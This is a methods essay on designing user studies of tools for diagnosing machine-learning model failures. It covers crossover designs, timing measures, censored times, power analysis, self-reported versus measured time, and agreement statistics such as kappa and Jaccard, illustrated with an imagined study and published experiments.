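*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) included a placebo condition in a test of written explanations of a model's forecasts of household electricity use. The readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. In one task, they judged how far off each forecast was, and were right 41.7 per cent of the time with the underlying data alone and 39.2 per cent with an explanation added, a difference well within chance. Across five tasks, the explanations raised confidence but never improved accuracy. The placebo condition indicated that the presence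 of text, not its content, raised confidence. Because the readers were language models, the experiment is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a guide to how people would respond.

Using a sham requires the researchers to mislead participants and explain this to them afterwards. An expert who uses both the real tool and the sham may also notice that one set of highlights is useless. It is safer to give the sham to a separate group, but twelve experts are too few for that. The imagined study therefore uses the same image browser without highlights as its baseline, and any advantage of the tool will include whatever the experts gain from believing in it.

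### The crossover design

Some experts will find twice as many failures as others, whichever tool they use. If six experts used the tool being evaluated and six used the baseline, a few strong experts in one group could produce a difference between the groups even if the tool had no effect. In a crossover design, every expert uses both, and the researchers compare each expert's two results.

This creates new problems, because one condition has to come first and the two pools may differ in difficulty. The researchers counterbalance the study, varying the order of the conditions and which pool is paired with each, so that neither the order nor the pairing favours the tool. They randomly assign three experts to each of four groups.

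The table uses invented numbers to show how this works. Suppose an expert makes 3 correct picks in pool A without the tool. The tool adds 2, practice adds 1 in the second session, and pool B is harder, which reduces the total by 1.

| Group | First session | Second session | Tool minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool, pool A: 5 correct | Baseline, pool B: 3 correct | 2 |
| 2 | Tool, pool B: 4 correct | Baseline, pool A: 4 correct | 0 |
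| 3 | Baseline, pool A: 3 correct | Tool, pool B: 5 correct | 2 |
| 4 | Baseline, pool B: 2 correct | Tool, pool A: 6 correct | 4 |

The average difference is 2, which is what the tool adds. If all 12 experts had followed group 4's order, the researchers would have credited the tool with 4 extra correct picks, and if all had followed group 2's order, they would have concluded that it did not help.

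Counterbalancing works here because practice helps equally whichever condition comes second. It doesn't remove carry-over, an effect of the first condition that changes results in the second. An expert who starts with the tool may notice that many highlighted animals are standing on sand and realise that the classifier depends on backgrounds. Checking backgrounds will still help in the next pool, even though looking for sand won't. Suppose this insight adds 1 correct pick to the baseline sessions of groups 1 and 2. Their differences fall to 1 and −1, and the overall average drops from 2 to 1.5, so the tool appears less useful because experts used what they learned from it in their baseline sessions.

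The researchers can look for carry-over by adding up each expert's two sessions. In the example, every group totals 8 without carry-over, while groups 1 and 2 total 9 with it. Among real experts, differences in skill will easily hide a gap of 1 between two sets of six people, so finding no gap is only weak evidence that there was no carry-over. It is more robust to compare the first sessions alone, which carry-over can't affect. In the example, the tool averages 4.5 correct picks in those sessions and the baseline 2.5, a difference of 2 again. With real data this estimate will be much less precise, because it compares different people and uses only half the sessions.

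Separate groups are better when the first session would reveal the answer to the second, as happens if both pools contain the same fault or the researchers have only one good set of material. Separate groups also make sense when a tool takes hours to learn and experts would be tired before they reached the second condition. However, this design needs more participants, and busy engineers are hard to recruit. For tools that experts can learn in a few minutes, a crossover with different faults is usually the better choice.

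### Training without giving away the answer

Experts who don't know the interface will spend the session learning it. Song and colleagues gave their participants a five-minute video and five minutes of practice before each version, including the reduced one. Unequal preparation would give the tool an advantage unrelated to its design. A fixed practice time may still be too short for some people, so researchers can instead ask each expert to carry out every basic operation, such as opening an image or marking a pick, once without help and record how long this takes. Subramonyam and Hullman recommend reporting learning time and anything that confused people, so that others know what to expect from the tool.

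A tutorial can also influence what people look for. Wesslen, Santhanam and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Anchored in a Data Storm*, a study of anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one receives. Their 94 participants, mostly master's students, had to decide whether each of eight Twitter news accounts was genuine or suspected of spreading misinformation. The software had two main views. One showed measures of each account's language, such as anger and fairness, and the other showed which accounts mentioned or retweeted each other. Two further views showed the tweets and the people and places in them.

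In the first of two rounds, every participant watched a general introduction. Two of the three groups also received four written hints and a video that worked through an example, starting with the language measures for one group and with the network for the other. The third group received neither the hints nor the video.

The example and hints made people more confident without making them more accurate. Average confidence was 82 per cent in both trained groups and 75 per cent in the group without an example, while accuracy was 72 and 70 per cent in the trained groups and 73 per cent in the other. The trained groups also paid less attention to what their training had left out, rating the importance of the tweets at 4.8 and 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.1 in the group without an example. The order of the views in the video mattered much less than whether people had received the extra training.

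In the second round, two groups each received hints and an example for only one view, and the third received all four hints but no example. People trained on the language measures sorted accounts by those measures far more often than the others. The group trained on the network view had the lowest accuracy, but neither a simple comparison of the three groups (p = 0.41) nor an analysis of both rounds together showed a significant difference. This is weak evidence for Wesslen and colleagues' warning that training on the network view can make decisions significantly worse.

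The effect on where people looked is a serious concern for a study of diagnostic tools, because looking in the right place is most of the task. However, these participants were students, and they were judging news accounts rather than debugging a classifier. Wesslen and colleagues advise researchers to give all important views equal coverage and to be careful with worked examples.

In the imagined study, a tutorial about cows on grass would give the experts a strong hint to check the backgrounds. A tutorial about blurred photographs would be just as harmful, because it would lead them towards images that don't count as correct picks. The researchers should therefore record one video that explains the controls without diagnosing anything, and let the experts practise on a few dozen correctly classified photographs of furniture.

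## Measuring how long experts take

Whether a tool saves time depends on when timing starts and stops. In the imagined study, an expert might make a first correct pick after two minutes, make the tenth pick after eleven, and finish writing about the cause after thirteen. A tool could help experts make their first correct pick sooner and still lengthen the session, because an expert who finds a real failure early may spend longer trying to explain it. The researchers should choose their main measure before they collect any times, or they will be tempted to report whichever measure favours the tool.

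### Choosing a measure

| Measure | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the first correct find | One confirmed failure is enough to act on, for example to hold back a release | Luck has a large effect |
| Time to finish | Everyone has the same amount of work, such as ten picks | Experts decide for themselves how careful to be |
| Time per judged instance | Every instance needs a verdict or a label | It ignores how well experts choose what to look at |
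| Correct finds in a fixed time | The search has no natural end | The result may depend on the length of the session |

The time to the first correct find depends partly on luck, because even someone guessing will soon reach a real failure. Random picking takes 6.5 picks on average to reach one among the 200 images, and 2.7 among the tool's 15 highlights. If every pick took equally long, the tool would cut this time by more than half even for a person who had understood nothing.

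Time per judged instance suits work in which people go through items one by one, such as labelling features with DECODE, which can be measured in minutes per label. It can mislead when a tool is meant to spare experts from looking at most of the images. An expert who studies only 20 well-chosen images for 30 seconds each spends longer per image than one who looks at all 200 for six seconds each, but finishes in 10 minutes instead of 20.

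A fixed time is usually best for open-ended searches. Gao and colleagues tested AdaVision this way, allowing 20 minutes per round for a classifier or a captioning model and 15 for an object detector. With the full tool, 28 of the 40 participants reached the limit of eight or ten failures of at least one kind, compared with 16 with the plain version. The full tool's advantage in the number of failing images ranged from 0.59 standard deviations for classification to 0.97 for captioning, which only eight people tested.

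Participants marked the failures themselves, so the counts include any images they marked wrongly. The full tool also showed its own guess about whether the model had passed or failed on an image, which may have influenced some marks. In a separate test without a time limit, one of the researchers labelled the first 100 images that each version retrieved for 12 broad topics. Gao and colleagues found more failures among the images from the full tool, so its advantage didn't come only from the participants.

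### Starting, stopping and pausing

In the imagined study, the clock starts when the 200 images appear, after the video and the practice. It stops when the expert presses a button to submit the ten picks and the sentence about the cause. Software records these times and the time of each pick, because an observer with a stopwatch would have to judge whether an expert who says "I think that's it" has finished. Some people write slowly, so the researchers also keep the time of the tenth pick as a second measure that excludes most of the writing.

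An expert who is interrupted, for example by a phone call, presses a pause button that stops the clock and hides the images, so that they can't be studied while the clock is stopped. The researchers should report how often experts paused and for how long. They shouldn't subtract periods without mouse movement, because the expert may be looking closely at an image.

Delays caused by computing are harder to handle. AdaVision retrains its small helper models after every round of marks, but this takes less than a second, so it hardly affects the measured time. Another tool might make the expert wait 40 seconds for each new grouping of the images. The total time, including the waits, is how long the work takes with the current software. Subtracting the waits gives an estimate for a faster version, but it is probably too low because people keep thinking while they wait. It's best to report both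 figures.

Preparation time should be reported separately. If an engineer needs 30 minutes to load a new model into the tool, and the tool then reduces the time per pool from 14 minutes to 9.8, it saves time overall only from the eighth pool onward. Unattended overnight computing takes none of the expert's time, but a team that needs an answer the same afternoon will still want to know about it.

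Experts should not think aloud during timed tasks. Talking takes time, and some people say much more than others. A tool that gives experts more to talk about will therefore look slower than it is. Having to justify each step may also make experts more careful than they would be alone, or lead them to notice something they would have missed. Researchers can instead record the screen while the expert works silently, then play the recording back and ask the expert to explain what happened.

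### Fast and wrong

A short time is worth little if the picks are wrong, and an expert can always be fast by stopping early. It's tempting to solve this by dividing the minutes by the number of correct picks, but some invented results show why that doesn't work:

| Expert | Minutes | Correct picks out of 10 | Minutes per correct pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works carefully | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Stops early | 6 | 2 | 3.0 |
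| Clicks at random | 1 | 1.5 on average | 0.7 |

The careful expert ranks above the one who stops early, as they should, but the person who clicks at random ranks above both. The calculation doesn't penalize wrong picks, even though in practice someone has to investigate each one.

A better combined measure is the time to a fixed number of correct finds, for example five. In the imagined study, ten random picks from the whole pool have a less than 1 per cent chance of including five correct ones, and ten random picks from the highlighted images have an 8 per cent chance. If an expert submits ten picks after six minutes and only two are correct, the researchers should record "not reached within 20 minutes". Recording "not reached within 6 minutes" would treat the expert, who chose to stop, as someone interrupted by an outside event who might otherwise have done as well as anyone else.

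Researchers should also report time and correctness separately, because a combined measure doesn't show which of them changed. For each condition, they can give the typical time to finish, the average number of correct picks, and the number of experts who reached five. They can show all 12 experts in a half-page chart of minutes against correct picks, with a line from each expert's baseline result to their result with the tool. If the tool makes experts faster but less accurate, whether it is an improvement depends on how many extra minutes its users would accept for one more correct pick.

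Counting the failures experts find in a fixed time doesn't solve the problem if nobody checks those failures. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) tested a tool for examining both the explanations that an image-and-text model gives for its answers and automated scores for the quality of those explanations. Sixteen people with experience developing or evaluating machine-learning models, 12 of them doctoral students, spent ten minutes with the tool and ten with a spreadsheet-style interface with the same kinds of information but no interactive filters. They were asked to find as many faulty explanations or questionable scores as they could.

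Participants identified an average of 2.44 potential issues with ExCritique and 1.69 with the spreadsheet. The difference of 0.75 was statistically significant, but its 95% interval ran from 0.04 to 1.47, so the tool could add almost nothing to the spreadsheet count or nearly double it. Participants opened about the same number of examples with ExCritique (6.25) as with the spreadsheet (5.56), and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.31).

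Nobody verified the issues independently, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge. Participants flagged about 39 per cent of the examples they opened with the tool and 30 per cent of those they opened with the spreadsheet. The tool's filters may have led them to more of the real problems. But participants may also have flagged some examples mainly because the scores looked odd, since the researchers had encouraged them to investigate examples on which the scores disagreed, and the tool had ready-made filters for such disagreements. The total of about 66 flags was small enough for two assessors to check how many were correct, without knowing which interface each flag had come from.

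Participants also had to think aloud and give their evidence for each issue during the ten minutes. If each explanation took 40 seconds, they would have spent 98 seconds explaining with the tool and 68 with the spreadsheet, which may have slightly reduced the tool's advantage. Hossain and colleagues expect this advantage to grow as people get used to the tool. That is plausible, since one participant said it took a while to work out how to find problematic examples, but only a longer study could confirm it.

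### Comparing times as ratios

Task times are usually skewed because they can't fall below zero but can run very long. For example, most experts might take 8 to 16 minutes and one or two much longer. In a small study, one slow session can change the average by several minutes.

Differences in minutes also give slow experts more influence than fast ones. An expert who goes from 20 minutes to 10 saves twice as many minutes as one who goes from 10 to 5, although the tool halved the time for both. Ratios treat both experts alike, but averaging the ratios directly can make the tool look worse than it is. If one expert takes half as long with the tool and another takes twice as long, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their average is 1.25, which suggests a slowdown even though the two effects cancel out.

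Logarithms solve both problems. For each expert, the researchers calculate:

log difference = ln(time with the tool) − ln(time with the baseline)

Halving gives −0.69 and doubling gives +0.69, and these average to zero. After averaging the log differences over all the experts, the researchers convert the result back into a ratio:

ratio = e^(average log difference)

Suppose all 12 experts finish within the limit and the average log difference is −0.357. The ratio is then 0.70, so a typical expert who needs 14 minutes without the tool needs 9.8 with it. The crossover design cancels the effects of practice and pool difficulty out of this average.

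Experts will differ in how much the tool helps them. Suppose the standard deviation of the log differences is 0.5. About two thirds of the experts would then have ratios between 0.42 and 1.15, so some would be more than twice as fast with the tool and others a little slower. The 95% interval for the average ratio is:

e^(average log difference ± t × standard deviation / √number of experts)

The multiplier t widens the interval because the standard deviation is estimated from only a few people. It is 2.20 for 12 experts and 2.57 for 6. With 12 experts, the part after the ± sign is 2.20 × 0.5/√12 = 0.318, so the interval runs from −0.675 to −0.039 on the log scale, or from 0.51 to 0.96 as a ratio. The tool probably saves time, but the saving could be from 4 to 49 per cent. With 6 experts and the same average and spread, the interval runs from 0.41 to 1.18, so the tool might save no time or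 might increase task time by as much as 18 per cent.

This kind of ratio describes the typical expert. A company that pays by the hour may care more about the total time, which depends heavily on the longest sessions. If a tool shortens most sessions but occasionally leads an expert to spend two hours searching for a fault that doesn't exist, the ratio may show an improvement even though the total time goes up. Publishing the individual times lets readers check for this.

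### Experts who run out of time

If an expert is still working when the 20 minutes are up, the researchers know only that the task would have taken longer. Statisticians call such a time censored. In the invented example below, the tool reduces everyone's true time by exactly 30 per cent. The recorded times don't show this, because expert E reached the limit in the baseline session and expert F reached it both in the baseline session and with the tool.

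| Expert | True time, baseline | Recorded | True time, tool | Recorded | Ratio of recorded times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0.70 |
| B | 11 | 11 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 0.70 |
| C | 14 | 14 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0.70 |
| D | 16 | 16 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 0.70 |
| E | 26 | over 20 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 0.91 |
| F | 34 | over 20 | 23.8 | over 20 | 1.00 |

The true baseline times average 18.2 minutes. If the researchers enter 20 minutes for the two censored times, the average falls to 14.8. Leaving out those two experts lowers it further, to 12.3 for the remaining four. With 20 entered for every censored time, the log method gives an overall ratio of 0.78 instead of 0.70, so the tool appears to save 22 per cent rather than 30.

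The median baseline time is 15 minutes whether or not the long sessions are cut off, so it is a safe summary as long as fewer than half of the experts reach the limit. To estimate a ratio, the researchers can use a survival model, which treats "over 20" as a range of possible times instead of a number. The accelerated failure time model is the most convenient because it also works with log times and gives a ratio. It needs an added term for each expert, since the two times from one person are related. With only 12 experts, the result will depend a good deal on the assumed shape of the distribution. The researchers should report how many people reached the limit in each condition. If pilot sessions suggest that many will, using a longer limit or a smaller task is better than relying on a model to handle the cut-off times.

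Researchers can also count how many people succeed within the time limit. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* did this to test SetMLVis, a tool that sorts the outputs of several object detectors by which models agree. Eight graduate students in computer science did five tasks with SetMLVis and with FiftyOne, an established open-source viewer. They had five minutes for each task, and the researchers marked a task as incorrect if the student had not answered it correctly by then.

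Three students found the two models that shared the most detections with SetMLVis, and none did with FiftyOne, where they had to go through the images and count. All eight found a pattern in one model's false alarms with SetMLVis, and four did with FiftyOne. On each of the other three tasks, at least seven succeeded with each tool.

These scores depend on both whether students could work out the answer and whether five minutes was long enough. The researchers say that all the tasks are possible with unlimited time, so the zero for FiftyOne mainly shows that its users needed longer. Pilot sessions had indicated that five minutes was a reasonable time to finish with at least one of the two tools, and a limit chosen this way can put the slower tool at a disadvantage. The results support the claim that people complete more of these tasks in five minutes with SetMLVis, but they don't show how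 much time it saves or whether it helps people understand the models better when they have enough time with either tool.

The overall difference was significant (p = 0.004). It comes from nine cases in which a student succeeded with only one of the tools, which was SetMLVis every time. Seven of the nine were in the two tasks described above. As in the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, the p-value is probably too low because each person contributed several results. Two of the paper's authors also ran the sessions and judged the answers.

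### How many experts

Researchers can use a power analysis to estimate how many people they need. It calculates the chance that a study of a given size will detect a given effect. The next table shows the results for the imagined study, assuming a true ratio of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The intervals are the ones researchers would get if they measured exactly these values.

| Experts | 95% interval for the ratio | Approximate chance of a significant result |
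|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.41 to 1.18 | 30% |
| 12 | 0.51 to 0.96 | 60% |
| 18 | 0.55 to 0.90 | 80% |
| 24 | 0.57 to 0.86 | 90% |

Researchers commonly aim for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which here requires about 18 experts if the tool saves 30 per cent of the time. With 12 experts, they would miss that saving about two times in five. To detect a saving of 10 per cent (a true ratio of 0.90), they would need well over 100 experts.

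A power analysis can be misleading if its assumptions or arithmetic are wrong. The SetMLVis researchers first calculated that five participants would be enough, but later found that the calculation was wrong and that they had needed more. They fairly note that they still saw substantial differences between the tools. But a small study can find a significant difference and still estimate its size poorly. With six experts and a standard deviation of 0.5, a time saving is significant only if the measured time ratio is below about 0.59. If the true ratio is 0.70, every study of this size that reports a significant saving will therefore exaggerate it.

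When experts are scarce, the researchers can give each one more pools to work through. If all the variation came from chance differences between sessions, using two pools per condition instead of one would reduce the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.35. The interval for 12 experts would then be 0.56 to 0.88, about as narrow as for 24 experts with one pool per condition. But some of the variation comes from lasting differences between people, which extra sessions can't remove, so the gain would be smaller. Each extra pool also needs its own planted fault.

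### Felt time and measured time

Asking experts how long a task took is much easier than timing it, but their answers can be badly wrong. The clearest evidence comes from programming rather than model diagnosis. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers that randomly allowed or disallowed AI tools for each task. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. According to *IACDM* (2026), a paper on methods for AI-assisted programming, the trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks, in projects the developers had worked on for an average of five years.

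Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would reduce their completion time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Specialists in economics and machine learning predicted even larger reductions, of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

The developers were skilled and doing familiar work, yet they thought the tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. If Becker and colleagues had used only a questionnaire, they would have concluded that the tools saved a fifth of the developers' time.

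The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on time in either group.

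METR considers these figures unreliable because the experiment lost many of the developers and tasks for which AI may help most. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR’s developer productivity research* that developers had come to rely on AI so much that they would not work under the control condition, which barred its use. METR thinks that by late 2025 AI was probably speeding developers up, and that the true effect could be much larger among the developers missing from the data.

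The same could happen in a study of diagnostic tools once experts depend on one. Those who gain most from the tool would be the least willing to work a session without it, so the measured time saving would be too small. Researchers can reduce this bias by getting everyone's agreement to both conditions in advance and by assigning the models, so that experts can't hold back those they would rather examine with the tool. They should also report how many people declined and why.

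METR (2026) describes surveys as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. They are cheap to run and can address questions that would otherwise be intractable, but METR thinks their most severe problem is that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) were similarly careful about what they concluded from self-reported times. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* presents their tool, DEFault++, which diagnoses faults in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It identifies the faulty component and a likely cause. In an online questionnaire, 21 participants, six of whom had never debugged a transformer, chose a repair for each of four real faults. They saw the tool's diagnosis for two faults and only the logs and other evidence for the other two.

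Participants chose the correct repair in 35 of 42 cases (83 per cent) with the diagnosis and 24 of 42 (57 per cent) without it. They also reported how long they took, but the researchers treat these reports as a measure of perceived effort, not task time, so the study provides no evidence about whether the diagnosis made participants faster.

Measured times would have been especially useful here because the tool named the right component for all four faults but the wrong cause for three of them. Participants still did better with the diagnosis on each of those three. On a fault in how a model tracks word positions, for example, 10 of 12 chose the correct repair with the diagnosis, compared with 4 of 9 without it. But the wrong cause may have slowed them down before they rejected it, and they may not have noticed the delay.

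Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, tested an AI assistant with 45 professionals who interpret genetic data. In one type of analysis, the median reported time fell from 60 minutes to 15, while the share of correct conclusions rose from 22 to 51 per cent. An error as large as the one in METR's first trial could not explain a fourfold reduction in reported time, so some of the saving is probably real. But even with the assistant, the experts reached a wrong conclusion in about half of the cases.

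In the imagined study, the researchers can ask each expert to estimate how many minutes they spent on each pool, then compare the estimates with the log. If the ratio is 0.95 in the log but 0.70 in the experts' estimates, the tool makes the work feel shorter without making it much faster. That may still be a reason to use it, since people are more likely to keep doing a tedious check if it feels quick.

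## Measuring whether experts pick the same instances

If two experts use the same tool on the same images and pick different ones, a team's list of failures depends on which expert it asks. Researchers measure agreement to find out how large this problem is. The results are easy to misread because experts can agree on the wrong images or make different picks that are all correct.

In the imagined study, experts pick instances from one pool, and researchers compare the sets they picked. In other studies, all the experts label the same instances, for example as "failure" or "no failure", and researchers compare the labels for each instance. If experts describe failures in their own words, someone has to decide which descriptions mean the same thing before researchers can compare them.

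### Two experts with ten picks each

Suppose experts A and B each pick 10 of the 200 images, and 6 of their picks are the same.

| | B picks | B doesn't pick | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picks | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| A doesn't pick | 4 | 186 | 190 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of images that both experts picked or both left out, here (6 + 186)/200 = 96 per cent. Nearly all of it comes from images that neither expert picked. Two people who each pick 10 of the 200 images at random share 10 × 10/200 = 0.5 picks on average, and 59 per cent of such pairs share none. Their raw agreement still averages 90.5 per cent.

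The share in common leaves out images that neither expert picked. It is the number of shared picks divided by the number each expert made, which gives 6/10, or 60 per cent. It is easy to understand but ambiguous if one expert made more picks than the other. The Jaccard index avoids this ambiguity by dividing the number of shared picks by the number of images that at least one expert picked, which gives 6/14, or about 0.43.

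Neither measure corrects for agreement by chance, which matters little when people pick 5 per cent of the images but a lot when they pick most of them. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) asked five people to group and name about 1,500 heatmaps from a bird classifier, leaving out any they couldn't interpret. The sets of heatmaps that two people named had an average Jaccard index of 0.79. But people named roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the heatmaps, and two people who each named 70 per cent at random would reach 0.54.

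Cohen's kappa measures how far two people's agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what two people would reach if they picked at random at their own usual rates. Here each expert picks 5 per cent of the images. Both would pick the same image 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of the time, and both would leave it out 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 per cent of the time, so chance agreement is 90.5 per cent. For six shared picks, kappa is (0.96 − 0.905)/0.095 = 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and negative values mean less than chance. When everyone makes 10 picks from 200 images, the formula simplifies to:

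kappa = (shared picks − 0.5) / 9.5

Kappa needs a fixed list of items that both people judged. Lewis and Sauro explain in *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* that in an open search, nobody can count the items that both people left out. The Jaccard index is therefore the better choice for a tool like AdaVision, which searches billions of web images.

Even with the imagined study's fixed pool, kappa counts every image an expert leaves out as a "no". The expert may have left it out because the classifier handled it properly, because they never looked at it closely, or because they had used all ten picks. To learn whether experts judge images alike, researchers should also ask all of them to label the same 40 or so images, including some that few people picked.

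### More than two experts

In the crossover design, six experts search each pool with the tool and six without it. Each group of six forms 15 pairs, and the researchers can average kappa over those pairs for each pool and condition. The pairs aren't independent, because each expert belongs to five of them. One expert with unusual habits can lower a third of the values, so the researchers should recalculate the average with each expert left out in turn.

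Fleiss' kappa measures agreement across a whole group in one calculation. For each image, the researchers work out what share of the pairs of experts agree. If four of the six experts pick an image, those four form six agreeing pairs and the two who didn't pick it form one, so 7 of the 15 pairs agree. The researchers average these shares over all the images, then correct for chance using the group's overall rate of picking. Fleiss' kappa can differ from the average of the pairwise kappas, but the two are equal in the imagined study because everyone makes the same number of picks. *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance* (2022), a study of how people label laughter, used the pairwise average because all its annotators had labelled the same material, whereas Fleiss' kappa assumes that the people who judge each item are a random sample from a large population.

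Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. According to *Rating Roulette* (2025), a paper on how consistently language models grade text, it works for any number of people, for categories or numerical scales, and when some judgements are missing. It compares disagreements rather than agreements:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For experts A and B, alpha is 0.58, practically the same as kappa. Alpha is more useful than kappa when each expert has labelled only part of the material, or when experts rate images from 1 to 7 and a difference between 6 and 7 should count for less than one between 1 and 7. The researchers set how much each difference counts with a distance function, a rule for how far apart two answers are. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) applies the same general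 formula to complex answers such as free text, where the result depends on whether the distance function is sensible.

| Material | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two sets of picks from a fixed pool | Shared picks, Jaccard index and Cohen's kappa |
| Two lists from an open search | Jaccard index |
| Labels from several people who all judged everything | Average pairwise kappa or Fleiss' kappa |
| Labels with gaps, or ratings on a scale | Krippendorff's alpha |
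| Descriptions in free text | Jaccard index after blinded matching, or alpha with a distance function |

### Low kappa despite high raw agreement

When one answer is much more common than the others, kappa can be low or even negative although people nearly always agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, two annotators gave the same rating for the form of a summary in 78.6 per cent of cases, but kappa was −0.11. They rated almost everything 4 or 5, so they would have agreed about as often by chance. There were too few poor summaries to test whether the annotators could recognise one, so the negative kappa doesn't show that they judged badly.

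*Causality in Requirements Artifacts* (2021), in which annotators labelled sentences from software requirements, also reports very low kappas despite over 90 per cent agreement. It recommends publishing raw agreement alongside kappa, as well as a measure less prone to this problem, such as Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently.

The recommendation to report raw agreement is sound, but AC1 would be a poor measure of agreement between sets of picks. If two experts in the imagined study picked ten images each and had none in common, raw agreement would be 90 per cent, AC1 would be 0.89 and kappa would be −0.05. Kappa is the better measure here because the experts agreed only about images that neither of them picked. The number of shared picks makes this obvious, so researchers should always report it.

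Rare categories also make kappa imprecise. In an example from Lewis and Sauro, two researchers agreed on 50 of 52 comments, but between them they assigned only five comments to the category in question. Kappa was 0.73, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.99.

### How a tool can create agreement

Suppose two experts using the tool consider only the 15 images it highlights. If each picks 10 of these at random, they share 10 × 10/15 = 6.7 picks on average, and their kappa averages 0.65, though only a third of their picks are correct. Even if they try to disagree, they must share at least five picks, because any two sets of 10 images chosen from 15 overlap by at least that much, so their kappa can't fall below 0.47.

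The table compares them with other pairs. The figures are averages, assuming that the experts who find real failures choose among the 30 at random.

| What both experts do | Shared picks | Shared correct picks | Kappa | Different real failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random from the pool | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 2.9 |
| Pick at random from the highlights | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0.65 | 4.4 |
| Make 6 correct picks and 4 wrong ones, without the tool | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.08 | 10.8 |
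| Make 10 correct picks, without the tool | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 16.7 |

Two experts who make no mistakes reach less than half the kappa of two who follow the highlights blindly. The usual labels for kappa make this more confusing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable, and the often-used Landis and Koch guidelines label 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and 0.21 to 0.40 "fair". Under those labels, the highlight followers have substantial agreement and the flawless experts only fair agreement. Agreement may therefore rise after a tool is introduced only because everyone is looking at the same short list.

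An experiment with clinicians suggests that this happens in practice, though less dramatically. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. An AI system gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored at least 60 per cent. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight recorded their own judgements first and could revise them after seeing the output.

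Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed more with one another than those who judged first, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 compared with 0.49. They also agreed more with the AI, accepting 71 per cent of its flagged findings compared with 65 per cent. But their accuracy was almost the same, at 91 and 90 per cent. For findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree most, those who saw the output early were more accurate when the AI was right (96 compared with 94 per cent) and less accurate when it was wrong (62 compared with 66 per cent).

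These differences are small, the two groups consisted of different people, and Fogliato and colleagues give no margin of error for the kappas. A more convincing sign of the flags' influence comes from findings just above and just below the 60 per cent threshold, where the AI was almost equally confident but only some findings had a flag:

| AI confidence | Saw the output from the start | Judged first |
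|---|---|---|
| 55 to 59 per cent, no flag | 20% reported the finding | 25% |
| 60 to 65 per cent, flag | 48% | 40% |

The increase was 28 percentage points for those who saw the flags from the start and 15 for those who judged first. Some increase is expected because the findings differ, but both groups looked at the same X-rays, so the flags probably account for most of the 13-point difference. Most of this effect came from findings that weren't critical to the animal's health. For critical findings, the two groups accepted nearly the same share of flags, perhaps because the radiologists took more care with these.

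### Separating agreement from the tool's pull

One remedy is to have experts record their picks before they see the tool's output. In the imagined study, they could choose ten images without highlights, then revise their choices after seeing the highlights. If a pair of experts shares two picks before and six after, the researchers know that the highlights produced the increase, and they can check whether the added picks are correct.

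The drawback is that people rarely revise a decision once they have recorded it. The eight radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 judgements, which was 5 per cent of those on which they had initially disagreed with the AI. This was probably too few, because the AI was more accurate than they were. Recording picks first gives a good measure of experts' independent agreement, but it can make a useful tool appear to have no effect. The extra step need not take long. Fogliato and colleagues found no reliable difference in time per X-ray between the two groups, whose medians were 139 and 152 seconds.

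A sham version can show how much agreement highlights produce when they contain no information, provided that two experts receive the same random highlights. If both followed them, they would again share 6.7 picks on average, but only 15 per cent of the picks would be correct. Giving every expert a different random set is better for measuring the effect on correctness, so researchers who want to measure both need more participants.

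Evaluators can also give experts different runs of the real tool. Suppose the tool ranks 30 images as suspicious and highlights a random 15 of them for each expert. If two experts each picked 10 of their highlighted images at random, they would share 3.3 picks on average, compared with 6.7 if they saw the same 15. This reduces the agreement caused by the highlights without deceiving anyone, but doesn't eliminate it, because different runs of one method tend to miss the same failures.

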